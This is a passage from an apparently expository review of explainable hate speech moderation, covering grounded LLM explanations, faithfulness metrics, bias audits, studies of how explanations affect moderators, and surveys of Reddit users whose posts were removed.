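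The checklist usually did better than a direct question. Girón and colleagues measured the chance that a system scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, the checklist scored 0.80 on HateXplain, against 0.63 when the researchers asked the model whether each post was hateful. The comparison gives the checklist an advantage, because its tree was trained on other labelled collections. With the smallest model, the checklist did slightly worse than the direct question.

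The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the language model on labelled posts. Fine-tuned models did better on posts from the collection they had trained on, but their scores often dropped more on other collections. In the most extreme case, the Mistral model scored 0.92 on HateXplain after training on it and averaged 0.66 on four other collections, while the checklist scored 0.83 on HateXplain and averaged 0.90 on the others. The gap was usually much smaller, and when the training data came from a larger and more varied collection, the fine-tuned models scored higher on new data too. The checklist's ten questions also take time, about 1.2 seconds per post for the Mistral model on one graphics card.

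### Free text, and models that read the rules

A language model can also explain its decision in ordinary prose, which can cover the word in question, its meanings, the rule and any doubtful points. But if it is prompted only to judge whether a post is hateful, it applies whatever idea of hate speech it learned in training instead of the platform's rule.

Some newer models take the moderation policy as an input. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The operator supplies a written policy along with the text, and the model returns a label and the reasoning that led to it. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, operators can use their own definitions and thresholds. A platform can therefore change what counts as hate speech by editing the policy, without training a new model. The larger model runs on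 a single data-centre graphics card, according to its description page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once and earned credit only if they got every label right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, about level with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models take too much time and computing power to check everything on a platform. For its own services, OpenAI runs smaller, faster classifiers first and sends the posts they flag to an in-house model of the same type as gpt-oss-safeguard.

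OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's visible reasoning can contain "hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the policy the operator supplied. A platform that pasted this reasoning into its notices could end up citing a rule it doesn't have. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* is less cautious, saying that the reasoning lets developers see how the model reached each decision.

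Mistral AI has since released Shieldstral-1.0-3B, a smaller model that also applies a policy from the prompt. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), published in November, compares it and gpt-oss-safeguard with a new classifier that learns its fourteen-category policy in training instead of reading it from the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also has a built-in policy. Classifiers with built-in policies can follow their own rules consistently, but a platform that defines hate speech differently would have to retrain them.

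### Inside *Explain the Flag*

Liartis and colleagues give their language model a definition of hate speech and, for derogatory words, a dictionary entry. They started with Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, because it is free, covers all three of their languages and labels many words "derogatory" or "offensive". They downloaded 11,310 English, 3,749 French and 965 Greek entries and removed words that can insult anyone without demeaning a group, such as "nerd". They kept "welfare queen" because it draws on stereotypes about the poor and about black women. This left 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries.

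People filtered the Greek list. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, filtered the English and French lists, and people checked samples. Claude also used Wiktionary's definitions to write a short description of each term, covering its hateful and harmless meanings and when it is offensive. Two legal professionals reviewed all the Greek entries and a tenth of the others, and found more than 90% satisfactory.

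The researchers also tagged each entry with the characteristics it demeans. The tags include occupation, physical appearance and political affiliation, and 774 of the English entries have the political tag. A platform whose rules don't protect political groups would have to remove those entries. Another 261 English entries are tagged for public institutions, although a UN definition of hate speech excludes remarks about states and public officials.

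The system runs two checks on every post. One, the vocabulary check, reduces each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, so the plural *adelfés* still matches *adelfí*. If two listed terms overlap, it keeps the longer one, for example "welfare queen" rather than "queen". If several forms share a lemma, it keeps the one spelled most like the word in the post.

A language model then receives the post, the term and its description. It identifies the term's meaning in the post, considers whether that is the hateful meaning, gives a verdict, and writes an explanation of under 100 words using the description's phrasing. Liartis and colleagues added the intermediate steps because an earlier prompt flagged nearly every occurrence of a listed word. The prompt includes instructions to assume a harmless meaning when the actual one is particularly hard to determine, and to make allowances for quotations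 and for people using a reclaimed word about their own community.

In the general check, the model gets the post, the definition of hate speech and the list of identity characteristics, but not the vocabulary. It looks for attacks on a person or group, so it can catch the post that calls a man a terrorist because he is Muslim, even though that post contains no slur.

If either check finds hate speech, the system flags the post. If both do, the language model merges the two explanations into one paragraph and cuts the repetition.

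### The football comment, and a nastier one

Suppose the system receives the comment "The *adelfí* missed again". The vocabulary check finds *adelfí* and passes its description to the language model, which has the text but not the video clip. The sentence doesn't show whether the word means "sister", so a model that follows its instructions should default to that meaning. The general check finds no group mentioned. Both checks clear the comment, so it stays up.

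However, the commenter can't rely on this. A quarter of the Greek posts that the Claude version flagged were harmless, according to a majority vote of human judges.

Suppose another viewer writes, "The *adelfí* missed again. Men like that shouldn't be allowed on the pitch." The word "men" shows that *adelfí* doesn't mean "sister" here. The vocabulary check should flag *adelfí* as an insult, and the general check should flag the call to exclude gay men. The merged explanation might read: "The comment uses *adelfí*, which can also mean 'sister' or 'nun', as an insult for gay men. It also says that gay men should not be allowed to play, which is discrimination based on sexual orientation." The platform would still have to add which of its own rules the comment broke, because the system uses the UN's definition of hate speech.

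### How much the system catches

Liartis and colleagues report three measures of detection. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. A system that correctly flagged one hateful post and missed 99 others would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02.

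For the test, 18 volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets: 600 in English, 600 in Greek and 400 in French. Three people labelled each tweet hateful, not hateful or unsure. The main results use the majority label and leave out tweets on which all three differed. The researchers ran the system with Claude and with smaller open-weight models based on Llama. Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

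| Language and model | General check alone (no vocabulary) | Vocabulary check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.90 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 0.96 / 0.86 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.29 / 0.45 | 0.96 / 0.91 / 0.93 |
| French, Llama-based | 0.93 / 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.73 / 0.81 |
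| Greek, Claude | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.85 / 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.84 |

The vocabulary check is usually right when it flags something, but it finds only about three in ten hateful posts, because most contain no listed term. A post is flagged if either check flags it, so adding the vocabulary check to the general check can only add flags, and it raised recall every time. Some of the added flags are wrong, so precision tends to fall. With Claude in English, the gain in recall outweighed the loss in precision, and F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.90. With the Llama-based model in English, the two cancelled out, and F1 stayed at 0.82. The smaller model gained most in French, where it had missed nearly half of the hateful posts without the vocabulary.

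Claude Sonnet 3.7 was released in February 2025, and a newer model may already recognize more of the vocabulary and benefit less from it. The scores also depend on who decides the doubtful cases. For 29% of the English tweets, the judges disagreed about whether the tweet was hateful. When the researchers counted borderline tweets as harmless, Claude's precision in English fell from 0.92 to 0.47.

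Precision would also be much lower on most platforms because a far smaller share of posts there are hateful than in the English test set, where half the tweets were. Judging by the English scores, the Claude version flags about 8% of harmless tweets. If one post in a hundred were hateful, it would correctly flag 89 of 10,000 posts and wrongly flag about 770, so about one flag in ten would be right. Actual precision would probably be higher, since the test tweets came from collections built to study abusive language, and ordinary chat is easier to recognise as harmless. Even so, a system like this seems better suited to explaining posts that users or a cheaper filter have already flagged than to searching a whole platform.

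### What grounding adds, and what it can't guarantee

A vocabulary entry is stored outside the model, so a user, a moderator or a member of the group concerned can read it and ask for a correction. They can't inspect what a model has learned about a word in training. Correcting an entry changes the definition given to the model in every later case. Written definitions also seem to improve detection. Vargas and colleagues found that adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt raised Llama 3.1's F1 on the Brazilian comments from 0.82 to 0.90. Liartis and colleagues argue that the vocabulary helps most with rare or new slurs, and that average scores dominated by common slurs would hide this benefit. This is plausible, but they report no separate test on rare words.

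But a source can be wrong or out of date. Wiktionary is slow to record that a community has reclaimed a word, and some of Claude's descriptions treated reclaimed uses as derogatory. The researchers corrected those they could, but only a tenth of the English and French entries have been reviewed. Even when an entry is accurate, the model can choose the wrong meaning from it. The football commenter would then get an explanation that cites an accurate entry but wrongly says he used an insult.

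Many explanations don't use a vocabulary entry. With Claude in English, both checks together caught 89% of the hateful tweets, and the vocabulary check caught 29%. About two-thirds of the successful flags therefore came from the general check alone, and their explanations are based on the definition, the post's own words and the model's judgement.

A good source doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its decision. In the general check, the model gives its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons may only justify a verdict it had already reached. In the vocabulary check, the model reasons first, but the prompt tells it to leave those steps out of the explanation users read. If both checks flag the post, the model rewrites the explanation again. Liartis and colleagues had people rate the finished explanations, but they didn't test whether the cited words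 had caused the flag, for instance by deleting those words and running the post through the system again.

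## Whether the explanations are right, and how they affect the people who judge posts

A system can correctly flag a hateful post but explain the decision badly, or wrongly flag a harmless post and give a well-written explanation for the mistake. Researchers look for these failures by asking people to rate explanations and by editing posts to see whether the system's decision changes. They also show explanations to people who judge posts and measure whether those people work faster or make better decisions.

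### Ratings of *Explain the Flag*

Liartis and colleagues asked 18 volunteers from online-safety organisations to label their test tweets and then to rate the system's explanations. The volunteers scored each explanation out of five for content (relevance, completeness and correctness) and for fluency (grammar and readability). The table gives the average scores.

| Language | Claude: content | Claude: fluency | Llama-based: content | Llama-based: fluency |
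|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

The Greek content scores are about a point lower than the French ones, and Liartis and colleagues think this is largely because of wrong flags. When the model flagged a harmless tweet, its explanation tended to include irrelevant details, and the volunteers gave those explanations lower scores. They also said some explanations exaggerated how offensive a tweet was. The explanations were readable even when the flag was wrong, so a user couldn't detect the mistake from the quality of the writing.

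Volunteers who gave a low mark could choose a complaint from a list. For Claude's explanations, the most common complaint in English and Greek was irrelevant information, which made up more than half of the total. In French, about three-quarters of complaints were that the explanation was too long. Nobody chose "incorrect details" in English or French, and it made up less than 2% of the Greek complaints. This is surprising because a quarter of Claude's Greek flags were wrong. Perhaps the details were true and only the conclusion was false. For example, it is accurate to say that *adelfí* can be an insult for gay men, even when the commenter meant his sister.

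These are good ratings from a demanding audience, but Liartis and colleagues didn't ask people whose posts a platform had removed whether the explanations were clear, fair or useful. The detection scores show that the vocabulary helps the system find hate speech, but the paper reports no ratings for explanations written without it, so the ratings can't show that it improves the explanations.

### Did the cited words cause the flag?

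The volunteers could see the tweet and the explanation but not how the model reached its verdict, so their judgments indicate whether an explanation is plausible. Testing whether it is also faithful to the model's decision requires an experiment on the model.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed the two usual measures in *ERASER* (2019), a collection of tests for models that highlight their evidence:

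comprehensiveness = confidence in the whole post − confidence without the cited words

sufficiency = confidence in the whole post − confidence in the cited words alone

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, according to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023). The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the cited words were sufficient.

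The nastier football comment is "The *adelfí* missed again. Men like that shouldn't be allowed on the pitch." Suppose the software is 0.90 confident that it is hateful, and the explanation cites only *adelfí*. If the confidence is 0.85 without that word and 0.40 with that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both scores are bad. The word is a plausible reason, and most Greek readers would have picked it, but the software's decision depended mainly on something else. If the explanation had cited "shouldn't be allowed", and the confidence were 0.45 without those words and 0.80 with only those words, both scores would be better, at 0.45 and 0.10.

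The measures also have weaknesses. Deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike the model's usual input, so its confidence may change for that reason alone. If a post contains two slurs and either is enough for the model to flag it, deleting one barely changes the model's confidence, so an accurate explanation that cites only that one gets a comprehensiveness score near zero.

The two measures can also rank the same models differently. Eilertsen and colleagues, who trained a model on people's highlights, describe its explanations as both closer to people's and more faithful. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that method and compared it with an older one, which trains a model to predict which words people marked before it learns to label posts. On HateXplain, the English collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, the newer method matched people's highlights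 much better (0.54 against 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1). It also did better on sufficiency (−0.01 against 0.07), where the negative score means the model was slightly more confident when given only the highlighted words, but worse on comprehensiveness (0.42 against 0.48). On a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, it did better on all three. So "more faithful" fairly describes the Portuguese model, but for the English one it depends on the measure.

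### Whose reasons count

A separate difficulty with plausibility is that people don't agree on the reasons. Muscato and colleagues report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Among the three people who judged each HateXplain post, agreement was 0.42 on whether the post was hateful, offensive or normal, and 0.49 on which words justified the label. Agreement between the two experts who judged each Brazilian comment was higher, at 0.75 on the label and 0.62 on the words.

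Researchers usually keep only the words that most people marked. Muscato and colleagues also trained models on graded marks, where a word marked by one person in three still gets some weight. On HateXplain, this brought the probabilities from the method by Eilertsen and colleagues closer to the real split of opinion among the people who had labelled the posts, but with one version of the older method they moved slightly further away. The results are more mixed than Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that graded marks generally improve both classification and explanation. Even with the method by Eilertsen and colleagues, the model trained on ordinary yes-or-no marks matched people's highlights best on the Brazilian comments, scoring 0.72 against 0.43 for the best graded version.

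For a platform, disagreement among the people who judge posts matters more than the choice of training method. A notice that cites one set of words can make a contested judgement look settled. A model that has learned how people's judgements differ could instead send contested posts to a human reviewer, or tell the poster that the case was close.

### Scoring written explanations automatically

Highlight scores don't work directly on a paragraph of prose. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, offer a way to mark written explanations without asking a person each time. They average four numbers between 0 and 1:

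HateXScore = (conclusion + quotation + group + consistency) ÷ 4

- *Conclusion* is 1 if the explanation states a verdict.
- *Quotation*, for a post the model calls hateful, is how far the model's probability moves when the researchers hide the words that the explanation quotes. It is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing, or quotes the whole post.
- *Group* is 1 if the explanation names a group on a chosen list, such as the UN's or a platform's own, and connects it to the hateful content.
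- *Consistency*, for a post the model calls hateful, is 1 if the group score is 1 and the quotation score is at least 0.3.

Hu and Lee tested the score on seven language models and six collections of posts in English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows the results for four of the models on HateXplain.

| Model | Verdicts that match the dataset | Quotation | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
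| Qwen-7B | 70.2% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.0% | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Llama-8B | 63.5% | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Mistral-7B gave the right verdict slightly more often than Llama-8B, but the words it quoted had much less effect on its verdicts. A platform that chose between them on accuracy alone would pick the model with the less faithful explanations. All of these models are now old, so this mismatch between accuracy and faithfulness is more useful than the ranking. The total scores are also inflated, because every model got full marks on HateXplain for stating a conclusion, which guarantees a score of at least 0.25.

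To check the automatic score, Hu and Lee had three experienced annotators judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. When the score was treated as a fourth annotator, agreement was about the same as among the three people (0.78 against 0.76 for quotation, and 0.75 against 0.73 for group). This is encouraging for the group score, which anyone can check by reading, but it is weaker support for the quotation score, because the annotators could only guess whether the quoted words influenced the model.

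A high score also doesn't mean that the verdict is right. Suppose the software removes the harmless football comment "The *adelfí* missed again". In its explanation, the comment is labelled hateful, *adelfí* is quoted as the evidence and gay men are listed as the target. The model's probability that the comment is hateful is 0.90 with the word and 0.10 without it. The explanation scores 1 for conclusion, 0.80 for quotation, 1 for group and 1 for consistency. The average is 0.95 because the explanation matches the model's decision, even though that decision is wrong.

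Hu and Lee suggest using the score as a diagnostic aid to find posts that people may have mislabelled. One dataset, for example, labels the post "hate white people" as not hateful. When a model disagreed with the dataset, annotators sided with the model 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 23% of the time otherwise. A moderation team could use the score to decide which disputed removals a person should review first.

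### Do explanations reveal bias?

If notices named the words behind each removal, auditors could count how often an identity word such as "gay" was the only reason. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of check works.

The researchers took comments that mention race, gender or religion but contain no slurs. In each comment, they swapped the identity word for another, such as "black" for "white", and measured how much the model's probability changed. A large change meant that the decision depended on the group. They then checked whether 16 variants of the standard word-weighting methods had given the identity word a large weight in the same comments.

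The better explanation methods gave more weight to identity words that had more influence on the decision. In one test, researchers ranked 4,000 decisions made by Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, according to the weight that a gradient method put on the identity word. Swapping the word changed the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the top half of the ranking and 0.09 in the bottom half.

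Asking a language model to spot the bias worked much less well. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 decisions biased, and those 86 were on average less biased than the rest. Asking it for the five words that mattered most and checking whether they included an identity word worked somewhat better. The average movement was 3.6 points for decisions where it listed one and 1.5 where it didn't. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, was a better judge but still did much worse than the gradient method. An auditor who wants to count words should therefore ask the platform for weights calculated from the model, because they are more reliable than the words a model lists itself.

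The weights were no good for choosing the fairest of several models. Running the word-swapping test on a sample of comments was more reliable and usually took less computation. But penalising a model during training for putting weight on identity words considerably narrowed the gap between groups in how many toxic comments it missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. A method's faithfulness score didn't predict how well it exposed bias, so a platform would have to test its chosen method for that directly.

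A system might also explain its decisions better to some groups than to others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested for this in hiring, medical, credit and legal decisions rather than hate speech moderation. Five models each received 80 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the person's identity, usually indicated by the name. The models were given the decision and asked only to justify it. Veldanda reports significant differences within the pairs on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. But the test was almost certain to find differences, because it checked whether the absolute difference was above zero, and almost any two paragraphs differ in length.

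Comparisons that record which group got more or longer explanations are more informative, but their results are weaker. Muslim applicants got fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants in 62% of pairs, and women got explanations about 17 words longer than men did. Only four of these 25 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Instructing the models to explain equally well to everyone made no significant difference to length or tone. Veldanda used only automatic measures, so it isn't clear whether a reader would notice the differences. It would be easy to adapt the design to moderation by sending a system the same insult aimed at different groups and having people compare the explanations.

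### How many explanations would defend a mistake?

Volunteers rated *Explain the Flag*'s explanations of test tweets, and about half of the English tweets were hateful. If only one in a hundred posts were hateful, about one in ten English flags would be correct, so about nine in ten explanations would justify flagging a post that wasn't hateful.

That calculation uses the share of harmless tweets that the system flags, which can be worked out from the published figures. In a sample of 100 English test tweets, 50 of them hateful, the Claude version would find 89% of the hateful ones, or 44.5. Since 92% of its flags are right, it would flag 44.5 ÷ 0.92 = 48.37 tweets, including 3.87 of the 50 harmless ones, or 7.7%.

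The table repeats the calculation for all three languages. It adds a case where 10% of posts are hateful, because Hu and Lee cite an estimate that more than a tenth of online posts contain hateful content.

| Language (Claude version) | Hateful tweets in the test | Harmless tweets flagged | Wrong explanations in the test | Wrong if 10% of posts are hateful | Wrong if 1% of posts are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
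| English | 50% | 7.7% | 8% | 44% | 90% |
| French | 54% | 4.5% | 4% | 31% | 83% |
| Greek | 38% | 18.8% | 25% | 65% | 95% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because everyday posts are easier to recognise as harmless than tweets from collections of abuse.

A test on a more ordinary mix of comments gave a milder result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier on comments from news websites to detect toxicity, a broader category than hate speech. They tested it on 4,000 other comments, 316 of them toxic. It classified 94% correctly, but 118 of the 314 comments it flagged (38%) were harmless. One was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton "looking down on us poor, deplorable masses".

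Dhara and Sheth examined individual mistakes with SHAP, a method that assigns weights to words. In harmless comments, the weight occasionally fell on a single swear word or piece of political jargon. They picked the cases by hand, so they can't say how often this happens. When it does, a short list of highlighted words might expose the error better than a paragraph would, because an author who sees that one harmless word got the comment removed has a clear complaint to make.

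### Faster decisions by professional moderators

Whether a wrong explanation does harm depends partly on who reads it before the decision. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts in three blocks of 800. In one block they saw only the posts, in another they also saw a general description of the rule each post seemed to break, and in another they saw tags on the post's own words. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the blocks varied between moderators.

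Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. With tags, they took 1.34 seconds (7.4%) less, so someone who judges 800 posts in about four hours would finish 18 minutes earlier. The general description made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds).

Individual results varied around the average. Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with tags, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. The three slower moderators had all started with the tagged block, and Calabrese and colleagues suspect these moderators were still getting used to posts unlike the ones they normally see.

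Afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. Most consulted the general description of the rule only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it, probably because they already knew the rules. These descriptions resemble the notices that platforms send to users, but users may not know the rules, so the result doesn't apply to them.

Moderators' faster decisions were no less accurate. Calabrese and colleagues had deliberately put mistakes in a fifth of the explanations. Half of these made harmless posts look like violations, and the other half gave wrong reasons for real violations. The moderators judged these posts about as accurately as they did without explanations. Professionals who know the policy well apparently don't just follow a wrong tag.

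The explanations in Calabrese and colleagues' experiment were tags from human annotators, not software. The researchers wanted to know what good explanations could do, and the best system then available for producing the tags scored only about 53% on F1, which combines precision and recall. Nine in ten posts in the experiment broke the rules. Moderators whose software was wrong far more often might learn to ignore the tags, which would then no longer save them time. Some moderators complained about errors even though 80% of the explanations were correct.

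Moderators also said that slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context most often leave them unsure in their ordinary work. Tags don't supply the missing meaning or context, as a note listing the three meanings of *adelfí* would. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that adding written explanations to the tags might improve accuracy on difficult posts, though not speed.

### Better decisions by people who aren't professionals

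In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 100 people recruited through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to tag words in a set of training posts, then trained a smaller model to tag new posts in the same way. Intent tags marked words that express something like a threat or derogation, and group tags marked mentions of social groups. For comparison, some participants saw tags on random words, and others saw either the probability the software assigned to its verdict or a random number in its place.

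| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random words tagged as intent | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random words tagged as group | 64% | 39.5 |
| Software's probability | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 |

Only the intent tags raised accuracy by much. Participants who saw them were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the software's own verdicts, so they weren't simply copying the software. Knowing that a post mentions a group doesn't help much, since harmless posts often mention groups too. An intent tag such as "threat" comes much closer to giving the answer. Wrong intent tags would presumably also do more damage than other wrong tags. The random tags don't test this, because people could easily see they were nonsense.

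Unlike the Snapchat moderators, these participants were slower with explanations than without, most likely because they were inexperienced. A professional can use a tag to skip part of a familiar routine, but for a newcomer it is one more thing to read. Carvallo and colleagues kept only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed, so their results provide little evidence about posts that divide experts.

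Participants rated the real highlights as more useful than the random ones. But they couldn't tell real probabilities from random ones, and they rated the software's apparent confidence almost the same in both cases (3.08 and 3.12 out of 5). Showing "92% likely to be hate speech" in a notice or on a moderator's screen may therefore make a decision seem more authoritative without helping anyone check it.

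### Wrong explanations that persuade

The clearest evidence that explanations can mislead comes from a study of an older model, OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not, regardless of which was true. 2,400 American respondents rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5.

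One tweet suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about its author's tweets. When GPT-3 was told to explain why the tweet was hateful, it wrote that the tweet played down the severity of Nazi ideology, which is close to the opposite of what the tweet means.

Explanations like that changed people's ratings. Respondents who saw no explanation gave tweets labelled not hateful an average rating of 3.16. The average was 3.64 among those who read an argument that the tweets were hateful, and 2.73 among those who read an argument that they were harmless. For tweets labelled hateful, an argument that they were harmless lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57.

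The researchers' most quoted figure, that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, is less reliable than the averages. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority verdict of three people who had read an explanation differed from that of three other people who hadn't. Earlier annotators had disagreed on half the tweets, so some verdicts would have differed even if neither group had read an explanation.

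GPT-3 was released in 2020 and often made crude mistakes. Newer models should make fewer, but they write better, so their remaining errors may be harder to spot. The respondents also weren't professional moderators, unlike the Snapchat moderators, who were not misled much by wrong tags. The difference could come from the moderators' training or from the form of the explanation, since a few misplaced tags are easier to dismiss than a paragraph of argument.

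Wang, Hee and colleagues found a partial remedy. When respondents saw the arguments for both verdicts side by side, their average ratings stayed close to those of people who had seen no arguments. In the version that worked best, GPT-3 reasoned step by step for each side, but the text averaged 173 words. Of the 300 ratings collected with it, 69 came from people who hadn't scrolled far enough to read it all. An adult reading at 240 words a minute would need about 43 seconds for the text, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole decision.

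## What users say after their own posts are removed: surveys

Because volunteers who rate explanations of other people's tweets have nothing at stake, several research groups have surveyed users whose own posts were removed. Most of these users had received little or no explanation, so their answers mainly describe how people see unexplained removals.

### How many users don't know why

Reddit consists of more than a million communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. When moderators removed a post, the site didn't automatically tell the author. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues wrote a program that picked subreddits at random and collected 10,000 recent posts. Three hours later, it sent a survey to anyone whose post moderators had removed. The researchers repeated this for a week. Of the people contacted,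 8.2% replied, which left 907 usable responses. Four-fifths of these came from men, and more than half came from people under 25.

About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. The survey also collected 849 written answers, some of which were counted under more than one theme. In 37% of them, the writer didn't understand why the post had been removed, 29% expressed frustration, and 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. One person wrote, "Whatever I did wrong, the mods should have told me up front."

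Some of this confusion was very recent. 42% of respondents hadn't known about the removal until the researchers' message arrived.

Users who accept a removal also don't necessarily learn from it. Some admitted that they hadn't read the rules, but only 3% of the answers mentioned a better understanding of how to post successfully. Others described themselves as trolls and had expected the removal. One kept posting unwelcome content in a subreddit for fans of an American football team because he hated the team.

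Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, read 380 reports from Onlinecensorship.org, a website where people reported that a platform had removed their content or suspended their account. The reports date from 2015 to 2017, and most are about Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In 108 reports (28%), the user wasn't sure which content had led to the platform's action. Only half of the users were confident that they understood what the platform had done. The Australian owner of a Facebook page, for example, learned only that one post contained "malicious or misleading content". The owner offered to delete the post, but Facebook didn't say which one it was.

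Reports filed with a campaigning website and the survey by Jhaver and colleagues both suggest that between a quarter and a half of moderated users didn't understand what had happened to them. People who file such reports are probably angrier than most, while Jhaver and colleagues sampled posts at random but got few replies. This estimate is still the most solid result from the surveys, because it is a simple count and doesn't depend on comparing groups of users. It may be out of date for the largest platforms, which now notify users more often.

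### Explanations, rules and fairness

Jhaver and colleagues also looked for factors associated with seeing the removal as fair and with expecting to post in the same subreddit again. They used regression, which estimates the link between two things while holding others constant, in this case age, education, gender and history on Reddit. The table gives standardised coefficients, where 0 means no link. The rows come from several regressions on different subsets of respondents, so small differences between rows mean little.

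| What the respondent reported | Thinking the removal fair | Expecting to post again |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an explanation | 0.384 | 0.088 |
| Learned something new from the explanation | 0.200 | no clear link |
| Noticed that the subreddit had rules | 0.068 | no clear link |
| Read the rules before posting | −0.314 | no clear link |
| Found the rules clear | 0.170 | 0.223 |
| Noticed the removal before the survey | 0.265 | no clear link |
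| Suspected beforehand that the post would go | 0.334 | 0.083 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.118 | −0.136 |

Noticing an explanation is linked most strongly with fairness. Given how widely the answers varied, 0.384 amounts to a gap of about one point on the five-point scale. On average, people who had noticed an explanation were roughly neutral about whether the removal was fair, while the others disagreed that it was. The gap in expecting to post again was only about a quarter of a point.

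The paper's regression shows that people who had read the rules were less likely to think the removal fair, although its abstract states the opposite. Many of them believed they had followed the rules, so the removal made no sense to them. One respondent lost a post in a subreddit about vaporwave, a retro style of music and art, because it didn't fit the subreddit's "aesthetic", though the respondent had thought it did.

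A link to the guidelines is unlikely to help careful users, because it sends them back to rules they believe they followed. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues in which directing users to generic guidelines lowered perceived fairness.

The link between explanations and fairness is harder to interpret because Jhaver and colleagues didn't record which users received an explanation. They asked whether users had noticed one, and people who accept a decision may remember its reason better than people who are still angry.

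The comparison group is also unusual. Of the respondents, 547 hadn't noticed an explanation and 379 hadn't noticed the removal. If nobody noticed an explanation without noticing the removal, about seven in ten people in the comparison group had just learned from a stranger that their post was gone. The regression therefore mostly compares getting an explanation with hearing nothing, and provides little evidence on whether an explanation works better than a bare notice.

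Moderators may also explain some kinds of removal more often than others. A mild, clear-cut mistake, such as asking a question outside the thread for questions, is easy to explain, and its author can easily accept the decision. Suppose that explanations have no effect. A hundred authors made mild mistakes and rate their removals 3 out of 5 for fairness, and a hundred others rate theirs 2. Moderators explain 60 of the mild cases and 20 of the others. The authors who got explanations then average (60 × 3 + 20 × 2) ÷ 80 = 2.75, and the rest average (40 × 3 + 80 × 2) ÷ 120 = 2.33. Explanations appear to add about 0.4 points despite having no effect. The real gap was more than twice as large, so selection would have to be stronger than in this example to account for all of it, but it could account for a good part.

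Most of the explanations were not grounded. Jhaver and colleagues, who had moderated subreddits, say that moderators often use ready-made messages that look quite general. They suggest this may be why it made no difference whether people thought a human or a bot had written the explanation. More than a third of the people who noticed an explanation said it told them nothing new.

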